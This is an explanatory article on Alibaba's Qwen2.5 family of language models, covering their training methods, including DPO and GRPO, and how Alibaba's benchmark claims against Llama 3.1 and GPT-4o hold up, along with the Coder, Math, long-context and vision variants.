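# Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, including Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math

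## The September 2024 release and its claims against Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released the Qwen2.5 family of large language models on 19 September 2024. Such models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer adjusts during training. Most Qwen2.5 models have open weights, which means anyone can download them and run or further train the models on their own machines. Alibaba did not release the training data.

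The general-purpose models come in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Alibaba released each size as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to answer requests and labeled "Instruct". It released two specialist lines, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, alongside them. Alibaba (2024) counted over 100 models in its announcement from the Apsara conference in Hangzhou. That count includes models for sound and images, and quantized copies, which store the same parameters at lower precision to save memory.

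| Model | Parameters | Layers | Context length (tokens) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 24 | 32K | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 billion | 28 | 32K | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.09 billion | 36 | 32K | Qwen Research License |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.61 billion | 28 | 128K | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.7 billion | 48 | 128K | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 64 | 128K | Apache 2.0 |
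| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 billion | 80 | 128K | Qwen License |

These figures come from the launch post by Alibaba's Qwen team. Context length is the number of tokens a model can take in at once; all seven models can write up to about 8,000 tokens in reply. Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that permits commercial use. The two exceptions are the 3B and the 72B, whose licences restrict commercial use, as the education company DeepLearning.AI noted in its news item *More, Better Open Source Options*. Alibaba made its largest claims for an open model about the 72B.

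Alibaba sold two other models, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, which the September posts list as Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Plus, only as an online service. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces computation by passing each token through only some of the parameters. The seven downloadable models are dense, meaning that every token passes through all of the parameters.

The models' architecture was conventional for 2024. In attention, a model draws on earlier tokens using values it stores in memory for each one. The 72B has 64 attention heads working in parallel, but they share 8 sets of stored values, which reduces the memory needed for long inputs. The three smallest models save space by using one table of token vectors for both input and output. In the 0.5B, that table still holds about a quarter of the parameters.

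### How Alibaba trained the general models

The Qwen team described the training in a technical report in December 2024. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens of text, up from 7 trillion for its predecessor, Qwen2, released in June 2024. The team used Qwen2 models to score documents for quality and discarded the weaker ones. It also used models to sort web pages by subject, then reduced the share of shopping, social media and entertainment, which are common on the web and often repetitive, and increased the share of science, technology and academic writing. Older Qwen models also wrote new training text, including text on mathematics and code, and reward models, which are trained to score answers, helped screen it.

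More than doubling the training data improved mathematics far more than general knowledge, and it did not raise every score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the 72B base model scored 86.1, up from 84.2 for the Qwen2 model of the same size. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 50.9 to 62.1. On two tests of short Python programs, the score rose by almost eight points on MBPP but fell from 64.6 to 59.1 on HumanEval.

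Post-training, which turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one, had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on over a million example requests paired with good answers. In this stage, the team wanted to fix particular weaknesses of the Qwen2 models, which wrote answers of about 1,000 tokens at most and were less reliable with tables and with JSON, a data format that programs can read.

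For the second stage the team assembled about 150,000 preference pairs, each consisting of a request, a better answer and a worse one. Many came from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where an answer that passed the check could serve as the better one and an answer that failed as the worse. The method, direct preference optimization, trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a request $x$ with better answer $y_w$ and worse answer $y_l$, it minimises

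$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{ref}(y|x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. At the start the two models agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then makes the better answer twice as likely and the worse answer half as likely, the bracket becomes log 4, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Only changes relative to the frozen copy affect the loss, so preferences the model already had do not reduce it.

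Because the pairs are fixed in advance, the model gets no feedback on the new answers it would give as training changes it. The last stage provided that feedback through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same question. The team sampled eight answers per question and scored them with a reward model.

Choosing that reward model was difficult. Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure how often a model picks the answer preferred by people or another trusted standard. The Qwen team found that a higher score on them did not predict a better language model at the end of training. A plausible explanation is that the benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates, which the benchmarks may not include. To find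 out whether a reward model is good, a developer therefore has to train a language model with it and test the result, which is expensive.

The change in post-training probably explains much of the jump in chat quality. On Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to difficult user requests, the 72B-Instruct scored 81.2, up from its predecessor's 48.1. None of the base-model scores changed nearly as much.

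### The comparison with Llama 3.1

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the leading open-weight model when Qwen2.5 appeared. It has more than five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba claimed that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was competitive with Llama 3.1 405B-Instruct and better in "several critical tasks".

On the 14 public tests in the team's own table, the 72B is ahead on eight and behind on six. It leads by wide margins on MATH (83.1 to 73.8), on the programming-contest problems of LiveCodeBench (55.5 to 41.6) and on Arena-Hard (81.2 to 69.3). It trails on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (71.1 to 73.3), on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA (49.0 to 51.1), on HumanEval (86.6 to 89.0) and on IFEval, a test of whether answers obey explicit instructions (84.1 to 86.0). It is also about a point behind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on LiveBench, a mixed test.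 None of the deficits is large, and the HumanEval gap amounts to four of that test's 164 problems. The DeepLearning.AI item lists seven wins for the 72B instead of eight because it also compares the model with Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

There is less evidence for the claim about the 72B base model. The team wrote that it achieved results comparable to Llama 3.1 405B's with a fifth of the parameters, but the table has no 405B score in 14 of its 22 rows. The 72B leads in five of the other eight.

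In December the team added results from its own tests, which outsiders cannot rerun. The team wrote in its technical report that the 72B-Instruct matched or exceeded the 405B-Instruct on every in-house measure except instruction following, but the report's table of English results shows the 72B behind on knowledge and comprehension as well.

DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor of Alibaba, ran its own comparison that same month. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers 22 tests. Llama leads on 12, Qwen leads on nine, and they tie on one. The table below shows some of these tests, with scores for the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o included.

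| Test in DeepSeek's comparison | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 405B-Instruct | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 71.6 | 73.3 | 72.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.1 | 17.1 | 38.2 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 76.7 | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, with step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 | 28.4 | 33.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, without it | 28.7 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
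| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 23.8 | 24.5 | 38.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 80.0 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 86.1 | 61.5 | 76.0 |

Several of DeepSeek's figures, including both models' scores on GPQA, IFEval and Arena-Hard, match Alibaba's to the decimal, so DeepSeek may have copied some published results instead of repeating the tests. The tests missing from Alibaba's table are more informative. On SimpleQA, where a model has to recall facts without options to choose from, the 72B answered about half as many questions correctly as the 405B. None of Alibaba's 14 public tests measures this kind of recall. A smaller model has less room to store facts, which may account for much of the difference.

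On LiveCodeBench, Alibaba reported a lead of almost 14 points over Llama, using problems published between May 2023 and September 2024. DeepSeek used only problems from August to November 2024. On these, Qwen led by under three points when the models reasoned step by step, and Llama was slightly ahead without that reasoning. Qwen's training data may have included some of the older problems, but the newer problems could also be harder, and the two companies may have used different prompts. The 14-point lead is therefore a poor guide to how the models compare on new problems.

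It is still fair to call the 72B model "competitive", which is a considerable achievement for its size. Its lead is secure in mathematics and Chinese exam questions but much less so in programming, and it is clearly weaker at factual recall.

The comparison with Llama is more one-sided among the smaller models. In the Qwen team's results, the 7B-Instruct beats Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on every test but IFEval, scoring 75.5 to 51.9 on MATH and 52.0 to 27.8 on Arena-Hard. The 32B-Instruct, which unlike the 72B carries the Apache 2.0 licence, matches the 72B's 83.1 on MATH and slightly beats that model on GPQA and HumanEval. The largest model therefore offered little extra for mathematics or short programs.

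### The comparison with GPT-4o

Alibaba's claim about GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, concerns Qwen2.5-Plus, which people could not download. In December the team described Plus as competitive with GPT-4o, and Turbo as competitive with the smaller GPT-4o mini, at better value for money. Only Alibaba's in-house tests support the claim about Plus, because the report's public benchmark tables don't include GPT-4o.

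The company had been more guarded in September, when its cloud division, Alibaba Cloud, wrote that Plus was "still underperforming compared to GPT4-o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet in some aspects". That launch comparison did use public tests. *More, Better Open Source Options* reports that Plus beat both GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet on MATH, LiveCodeBench and Arena-Hard, the same three tests on which the 72B had its most striking leads over Llama.

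The September post gives scores for both Turbo and GPT-4o mini on 13 tests, and Turbo leads on six of them. It is well ahead on MATH (81.0 to 70.2) and well behind on Arena-Hard (68.4 to 74.9). Overall, the two models look roughly comparable.

Outside comparisons with GPT-4o mostly use the 72B-Instruct, so they test the claim about Plus only indirectly, but they are useful to anybody deciding whether the open model could replace OpenAI's. In DeepSeek's comparison, GPT-4o leads on 16 of 22 tests. Its widest leads are on SimpleQA, where it answered four times as many questions correctly, and on SWE-bench Verified, where models have to fix reported faults in existing software. The 72B leads on all three mathematics tests, two of the three Chinese tests and, by about a point, programming contests from the site Codeforces.

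Alibaba later published a similar result itself. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and GPT-4o is ahead on 14 of 23 tests. Several of those leads are under one point, but GPT-4o leads by 81.1 to 61.8 on creative writing, 72.5 to 63.4 on calling outside software tools, and 78.8 to 69.6 on regional knowledge across 44 languages. Qwen2.5 leads on all five mathematics tests. By then Alibaba was using the 72B model as a benchmark for Qwen3 to beat, so it had less reason to present the older model favorably.

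Small differences in any of these tables mean little, because a change of settings can produce gaps of two or three points between models tested by different companies. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, DeepSeek measured the 72B at 23.3 and Alibaba measured it at 18.9, even though both averaged over many attempts.

Other rankings place the model close to GPT-4o in some uses and far from it in others. In a table of Arena-Hard results from the Stanford AIMS Lab, the 72B-Instruct scored 0.668, practically level with the May version of GPT-4o, a little above the August version (0.655) and clearly above Llama 3.1 405B (0.608). However, Arena-Hard uses an OpenAI model as the judge, and its ratings may differ from a human reader's. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, ran a copy of the 72B stored at 8-bit precision. Its rank varied widely even within law, from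 third of 47 models on questions about contracts and fifth of 43 on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, to 31st of 39 on case law. It came 14th of 24 on medical exam questions.

The broadest independent measure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Qwen2.5-72B scores 127 on Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B* page, five points above Alibaba's June 2024 model and level with the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two also tie at 49% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, but Qwen leads 63% to 53% on the most difficult MATH problems. Another Epoch AI table lists the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.25, with an uncertainty range of about 127 to 133, so any overall advantage for OpenAI was small.

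That parity supports Alibaba's claims better than its in-house tests do, because the result comes from outside the company and concerns a model that others can examine. But an index can hide differences that matter to a user, since strength in mathematics can offset weakness elsewhere. None of the benchmarks on Epoch's page tests factual recall in the way SimpleQA does. At its release, the 72B ranked sixth of the 75 models that Epoch tracked. It now ranks 173rd of 248, and the best score on the index is 173.

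## The code and mathematics models, September to November 2024

Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math by training Qwen2.5 base models further on specialist text. It used the mathematics corpus for the code models too, and added the code and mathematics data it had assembled for both to the general models' training data. This addition probably explains part of the general models' strength in mathematics.

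The Qwen team released the 1.5B and 7B sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder in September 2024 with the rest of the family, and added the 0.5B, 3B, 14B and 32B sizes in November. All but the 3B carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Qwen2.5-Math came out in September in 1.5B, 7B and 72B sizes, a month after its predecessor, Qwen2-Math. The team recommended it only for mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

### How Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder

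*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes training on about 5.5 trillion tokens in two stages. The first used 5.2 trillion tokens of single files and other texts, in pieces of up to 8,192 tokens. The second used about 300 billion tokens of long code data from whole repositories (the collections of files that make up a software project), in pieces of up to 32,768 tokens. Code in one file often calls functions from another, and a model can learn these links only if the files appear in the same piece of training text.

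The blogger Simon Willison (2024) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who considered the extra data the main innovation. Clark put the total at about 23 trillion tokens, including the general models' 18 trillion, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3. Some of that text may be counted twice, because the general models had already trained on code data from the Coder project.

The source code came from public GitHub repositories created before February 2024 and covered 92 programming languages. The team added web pages that mix code with explanation, such as tutorials, and filtered them in four rounds with small, simple classifiers. The filtering raised a 1.5B model's average score on HumanEval and MBPP from 41.6% to 46.8%. Larger classifiers brought no significant benefit. An older Alibaba model, CodeQwen1.5, wrote additional code. The team kept only the programs that ran without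 errors, though these could still give wrong results.

The models also learned to fill gaps in existing code. A language model predicts text from left to right, so when a programmer adds a line in the middle of a file, the model would normally see only the code above it. Fill-in-the-middle training rearranges the text so that the model also sees the code below the gap. In the function below, the missing line is `total = sum(numbers)`.

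```python
def average(numbers):
    # missing line
    return total / len(numbers)
```

The training text starts with a marker and the code before the gap, followed by a second marker and the code after the gap. A third marker introduces the missing line. The model still predicts from left to right, but when it reaches the missing line, its input already includes the `return` statement, which uses a variable called `total` that the code has not yet defined. In the repository stage, the project's other files come first, so the model can use them too.

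On CrossCodeEval, which tests completions that depend on other files, the 32B base model reproduced the original code exactly in 57.1% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the 33B DeepSeek-Coder and 49.5% for Mistral's 22B Codestral. On a related test that required whole functions, the 32B model's rate was only 16.4%, but exact matching is a harsh standard there because programmers can write the same function correctly in many ways.

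### The mix of code, text and mathematics

Before settling on a recipe, the team compared three mixes of training data for the 7B model.

| Test | Pure code | 85% code, 10% text, 5% mathematics | 70% code, 20% text, 10% mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common coding tests | 49.8 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 40.3 | 36.2 | 38.3 |
| MATH | 10.3 | 26.1 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K | 23.8 | 52.5 | 64.5 |
| MMLU | 42.8 | 56.8 | 62.9 |
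| Average of seven tests | 37.3 | 48.9 | 55.0 |

Hui and colleagues report an average of 31.3 for pure code, but the seven scores they list for it average 37.3. The team chose the mix with 70% code, which has the best average whichever figure is used for pure code.

The Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report suggests that text and mathematics may improve coding once there is enough of each. The evidence for this is thin, because the mix with 70% code beats the one with 85% on coding tests, but pure code beats both. The experiment better supports a more modest conclusion, that the 70% mix scores one or two points lower than pure code on coding tests and much higher on other tests. The finished 7B base model scored 46.6 on MATH, while DeepSeek-Coder's 33B base model scored 14.4.

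### Fine-tuning on code that passes tests

The team turned the base models into assistants by fine-tuning them first on tens of millions of varied but low-quality examples, then on millions of better ones. Many of the examples began as snippets from GitHub. For each snippet, one model generated a request that the snippet might answer, a code model generated the response, and another model scored the pair.

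Unlike most text, code can be checked by a computer. The team built a sandbox, an isolated environment that generates tests for a piece of code, runs it and records whether it passes. For self-contained problems, the team also used the results to pick the better and worse answers for direct preference optimization, the method it used on the general models. When code was too complex to test this way, a language model judged which answer was better.

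### Whether the 32B model matched GPT-4o at coding

In a post on 12 November 2024, the Qwen team described Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as "matching the coding capabilities of GPT-4o". The technical report gives scores for both models, as well as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | o1-mini |
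|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 |
| BigCodeBench (tasks using software libraries) | 49.6 | 50.1 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| MultiPL-E (eight programming languages) | 79.4 | 79.1 | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a function's inputs and outputs) | 79.3 | 83.9 | 85.8 | 93.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems, July to September 2024) | 31.4 | 34.6 | 31.6 | 60.0 |
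| Aider (code editing, two tries) | 73.7 | 74.4 | 86.5 | 70.7 |

The CRUXEval figures are averages of the test's two tasks. Across the 12 main scores the report gives for both models, including variants of these tests, the 32B leads GPT-4o on seven and trails on five. But Ben Jiang of the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, reported at the time that the 32B was ahead in nine of 12 evaluations.

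Most of the gaps are tiny, and the lead on HumanEval is a single problem. LiveCodeBench deserves more weight because its problems are newer than the GitHub repositories in the training data. GPT-4o is about three points ahead on that test, but o1-mini scored nearly twice as high as either model, so matching GPT-4o in November 2024 did not mean matching the best model available.

An outside test supports the code-editing result. The developers of Aider, an open-source programming assistant, test models on 133 Python exercises. A model that fails an exercise sees the error output and gets a second try. Aider's creator, Paul Gauthier, ran the 32B model and got 71.4%, as Willison (2024) reported. Alibaba's own score was 73.7%, or three more exercises solved, and it measured GPT-4o at one exercise more than that. Gauthier also tested quantized copies, and none scored higher than the original,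 which is a 66-gigabyte download. Many people who run the model on their own machines need a smaller copy, so they may get worse results than the published ones.

Alibaba's claim is fair for short, self-contained tasks. None of the tests in the table involves repairing a large existing program, where GPT-4o was far ahead of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B.

### How one generation of mathematics models trained the next

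The mathematics models relied even more on text written by earlier models. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, starting with Qwen2-Math, which Alibaba released in August 2024. The team collected mathematical web pages, exam questions and code for that model, and used a small Qwen2 model to score their quality. The general-purpose Qwen2-72B-Instruct then wrote more questions and answers. The resulting corpus held 700 billion tokens.

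After finishing Qwen2-Math, the team used its 72B version to generate more training text for its successor, Qwen2.5-Math. They also gathered new material, much of it in Chinese, and the second corpus came to over 1 trillion tokens.

The new base models scored between 5.0 and 6.3 points higher on MATH than their predecessors. The 7B model scored 55.4, above the 53.8 of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The team credited the new corpus, but the new models also started from Qwen2.5 instead of Qwen2, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

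For fine-tuning, the team had its best current model write several solutions to each problem with chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning before the final answer. If the correct answer was known, the team kept only solutions that reached it. For problems that a model had generated, the team relied on a weighted majority vote among the solutions, which fails when most of them make the same mistake. The team then chose the solutions that a reward model scored highest. The final set had 2 million solutions in English and 500,000 in Chinese.

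To train that reward model, the team took 618,000 problems with six answers each and marked each answer right or wrong by its final result. It dropped problems where all six were right or all six were wrong, since those offer nothing to compare. If $k$ of the six answers are right, there are $k(6-k)$ ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Training minimises the average over these pairs of

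$$-\log\sigma(r_{right}-r_{wrong})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. With two right answers and four wrong ones there are eight pairs. A pair adds about 0.13 to the total if the right answer scores two points higher than the wrong one, but about 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

The team wanted the reward model to give finer feedback on reasoning and intermediate steps. However, the labels depend only on final answers, so a solution with faulty reasoning counts as good if its answer is right. The model can learn to recognize sound reasoning only indirectly, from whatever tends to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

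### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. The team had its fine-tuned models attempt each candidate problem eight times and kept the ones they solved two to five times, about 66,000 in all. It considered the rest either too hard for the model or already mastered.

During training the model writes 32 answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward

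$$r=\sigma(0.5\,r_m)+(r_v-1)$$

Here $r_m$ is the reward model's score, and $r_v$ is 1 if an automatic check finds the final answer correct and 0 if not. A correct answer with $r_m=0$ gets a reward of 0.5, while a wrong answer with a high score of $r_m=4$ gets about −0.12. Rewards are always between 0 and 1 for correct answers and between −1 and 0 for wrong ones, so a wrong answer always gets a lower reward than a correct one, whatever the reward model's scores.

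GRPO then compares each reward with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage, $\hat{A}_i$. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the cost of that model. The calculation for a group of four answers looks like this:

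| Answer | Reward model's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well rated | 2 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| Correct, rated neutrally | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, well rated | 4 | −0.12 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, poorly rated | −2 | −0.73 | −1.45 |

The mean reward is about 0.10 and the standard deviation about 0.57. The automatic check alone would give both correct answers an advantage of 1 and both wrong ones an advantage of −1. The reward model adds a ranking among the correct answers and among the wrong ones.

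When every answer in a group is wrong, that ranking makes the mean negative and gives the best-rated wrong answer a positive advantage, so training makes that answer more likely. The choice of problems makes this rare. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time would fail all 32 independent attempts in only about one in 10,000 groups.

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. For token $t$ of answer $i$, the quantity it maximises is

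$$\min\left[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\right]-\beta D_{KL}$$

Training averages this over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group, then over problems. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. If $\epsilon$ were 0.2, for example, a token in a good answer would bring no further gain once it had become 20% more likely. The last term, with $\beta$ set at 0.001, penalises the model for differing from a fixed reference copy.

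### Results with and without Python

Qwen2.5-Math can solve problems using chain of thought alone or tool-integrated reasoning, in which it writes Python code, has it run and continues from the result. Running code helps with tasks such as finding the eigenvalues of a matrix, where a model may choose the right method but make arithmetic errors. During reinforcement learning, the team excluded the Python output from the training calculation because the model had not written it.

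| Instruction-tuned model | MATH | MATH with Python | AIME 2024 (of 30) | AIME with Python | AMC 2023 (of 40) | AMC with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75.8 | 79.9 | 3 | 7 | 24 | 20 |
| 7B | 83.6 | 85.2 | 5 | 6 | 25 | 27 |
| 72B | 85.9 | 88.1 | 9 | 12 | 28 | 28 |

Without Python, the 72B math model scores 85.9 on MATH, compared with 81.1 for the August version of GPT-4o. The general Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was trained on much of the same mathematics data, is less than three points behind at 83.1. The gains for small models are more impressive, since the 7B math model slightly outscores the general 72B on this test.

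Python helped most on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, where the 72B rose from 49.0 to 60.6. It gave no clear advantage on Chinese tests, and the 1.5B's average there fell from 76.1 to 73.4. Yang and colleagues mistakenly put the 72B 17.5 points ahead of GPT-4o on the Chinese tests without Python, but the individual scores give a lead of 15.5.

The team tried to keep test questions out of the training data by removing passages that shared 13 consecutive words or symbols with a test and closely resembled it overall. This also removed near copies, such as a problem that differed from a test question only in asking for the remainder after dividing by 8 instead of 9. For the main training corpus, the report names only GSM8K and MATH as examples of the tests used for filtering. For later stages, the filter covered every test in the report. Outside researchers later examined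 whether this filtering was enough.

AMC is another American mathematics contest, much easier than AIME. The 72B solved nine of 30 AIME problems without Python, compared with two for Claude 3 Opus and one for GPT-4 Turbo. Google's specialist mathematics version of Gemini 1.5 Pro solved seven, but a difference of two problems is weak evidence that the 72B is better. In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA announced a model that surpassed the 7B, which they called the previous best in its class.

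The most striking contest results came when the models wrote 256 solutions to each problem with Python and the reward model picked one. With this method, the 72B solved 39 of the 40 AMC problems. On AIME, the 7B solved 21 problems and the 1.5B solved 19, the same number as the 72B. The smaller models' results also depend on the reward model, which has 72 billion parameters.

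## The 2025 long-context and vision models, and who used the family

In January 2025, Alibaba released two Qwen2.5 models that read up to 1 million tokens, enough for several novels, and Qwen2.5-VL, a series that takes images and video as well as text. Over the next two months it released three more models. Qwen2.5-Max is a large mixture-of-experts model available only online. Qwen2.5-Omni takes sound as well as text, images and video, and can reply in speech. QwQ-32B reasons at length before it answers.

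### Reading a million tokens

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M can process up to one million tokens of context and have open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. The online-only Qwen2.5-Turbo has the same context limit. Training on such long texts takes a lot of computation because a model normally compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

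The Qwen team trained the models in stages to save computation, according to *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The training sequences grew from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, 65,536, 131,072 and finally 262,144. Distant parts of ordinary text seldom depend on one another, so the team added exercises that require the model to connect them, such as restoring the order of shuffled paragraphs. The team tracked progress with RULER, a test that includes finding several facts hidden in irrelevant text. On texts of 128K tokens, the 14B model scored 37.6 after the 32,768-token stage and 87.6 after the last.

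A technique called Dual Chunk Attention then extends the limit to 1 million tokens without further training. Attention takes account of how far apart two tokens are, and models handle distances beyond their trained range badly. A model trained on 262,144 positions has been trained on distances only up to 262,143, but in a text four times as long, the first and last tokens are over a million positions apart. Dual Chunk Attention splits the text into chunks and remaps the distances between tokens so that none exceeds the trained range. Tokens in the same chunk keep their true distances, as do close neighbors on either side of a boundary, so the model still reads each passage in the right order. The remapping discards only the exact distances between passages that are far apart.

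The team combined this with YaRN, which scales up the scores that determine each token's weight so that attention stays focused when the input is long. The scores increase by about 30% when the input is four times the training length.

Both techniques also work on the ordinary Qwen2.5 models, which had trained on at most 32,768 tokens. These are the RULER scores at 128K tokens:

| Size | Ordinary model without the extension | Ordinary model with it | 1M model |
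|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.4 | 55.1 | 84.4 |
| 14B | 53.0 | 78.1 | 92.2 |
| 72B | 67.0 | 88.4 | none released |

The 128K context length that Alibaba advertised for its larger models in September 2024 therefore depended heavily on the extension. Even with it, the ordinary 7B model was unreliable at that length, and training on longer texts raised the score by another 29 points.

Reading a million tokens is also slow. Sparse attention speeds it up by comparing each token only with the earlier ones likely to matter. Together with other software improvements, it cut the 14B's reading time for a million tokens from 12.2 minutes to 109 seconds on NVIDIA H20 chips. Across models and chips, the speed-up ranged from 3.2 to 6.7 times. With the original version of the method, the 7B's success at finding hidden facts fell to 60% or lower in some texts beyond 400,000 tokens. The team's refinements restored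 most of the lost accuracy.

The main evidence that the models work at a million tokens is a test in which they have to find a number hidden in irrelevant text. The 14B found it every time, and the 7B made a few errors. But such a number stands out, so a model can find it without following an argument or connecting two passages. With the extension, the ordinary 7B found the number over 80% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens, but scored only 55.1 on RULER at an eighth of that length. On LV-Eval, where a model has to combine scattered evidence, the 14B-1M's score fell from 54.5 at 16K tokens to 43.3 at 256K, the longest texts in that test.

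### Images, video and computer screens

Qwen2.5-VL came out in 3B, 7B and 72B sizes, and a 32B version followed in March 2025. The licences match those of the text models. Each model combines an image encoder, which turns pictures into tokens, with a Qwen2.5 language model. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 4.1 trillion tokens of images, video and text.

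Qwen2.5-VL processes images at close to their native resolution. Many earlier systems shrank every picture to a fixed size, which can make small print illegible. Qwen2.5-VL uses one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a page of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 1,200 tokens, while a small icon becomes only a few. Full attention would take a lot of computation on large images, so 28 of the encoder's 32 layers use window attention, which compares only the parts of an image within the same square of 112 by 112 pixels. The other four layers compare parts across the whole image.

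For video, the model numbers frames by when they appear instead of by their order, so it can tell a one-second gap from a ten-second one at any frame rate. Alibaba soon abandoned this method. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that it produced very large, widely spaced position numbers in long videos and needed costly training data at many frame rates. The newer models read timestamps written as text. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found another weakness. The encoder processes frames in groups of two and never compares one group with another, so the language model has to infer any longer movement.

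Alibaba also trained Qwen2.5-VL to operate computers and phones. The model receives a screenshot and outputs an action, such as clicking at a particular point. In the table, the Claude scores on the two screen tests appear to be for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other Claude scores are for the June version.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
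|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 70.2 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 74.8 | 63.8 | 67.7 |
| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 96.4 | 91.1 | 95.2 |
| CC-OCR (reading text in images) | 79.8 | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| CharXiv (reasoning about scientific charts) | 49.7 | 47.1 | 60.2 |
| LVBench (long videos) | 47.3 | 30.8 | not reported |
| LongVideoBench (long videos) | 60.7 | 66.7 | not reported |
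| ScreenSpot (finding items on a screen) | 87.1 | 18.1 | 83.0 |
| OSWorld (completing desktop tasks) | 8.8 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

Alibaba claimed that the 72B model matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with particular strength in documents and diagrams. Its own results support this for reading documents, but Claude was clearly better at reasoning about charts, and the two long-video tests gave conflicting results. When operating software, the model was much better at finding the right button than at completing a task. It completed fewer than one in ten OSWorld tasks, although it scored 35% on a similar test with Android phones.

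### Downloads and derivative models

Most developers get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts them and counts downloads. In August 2026 Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it had released more than 460 open models and that users had made over 300,000 derivative models by training them further. It also announced more than 3 billion downloads, which Fortune gives as the total for the previous six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, instead describes the figure as a cumulative total across all platforms.

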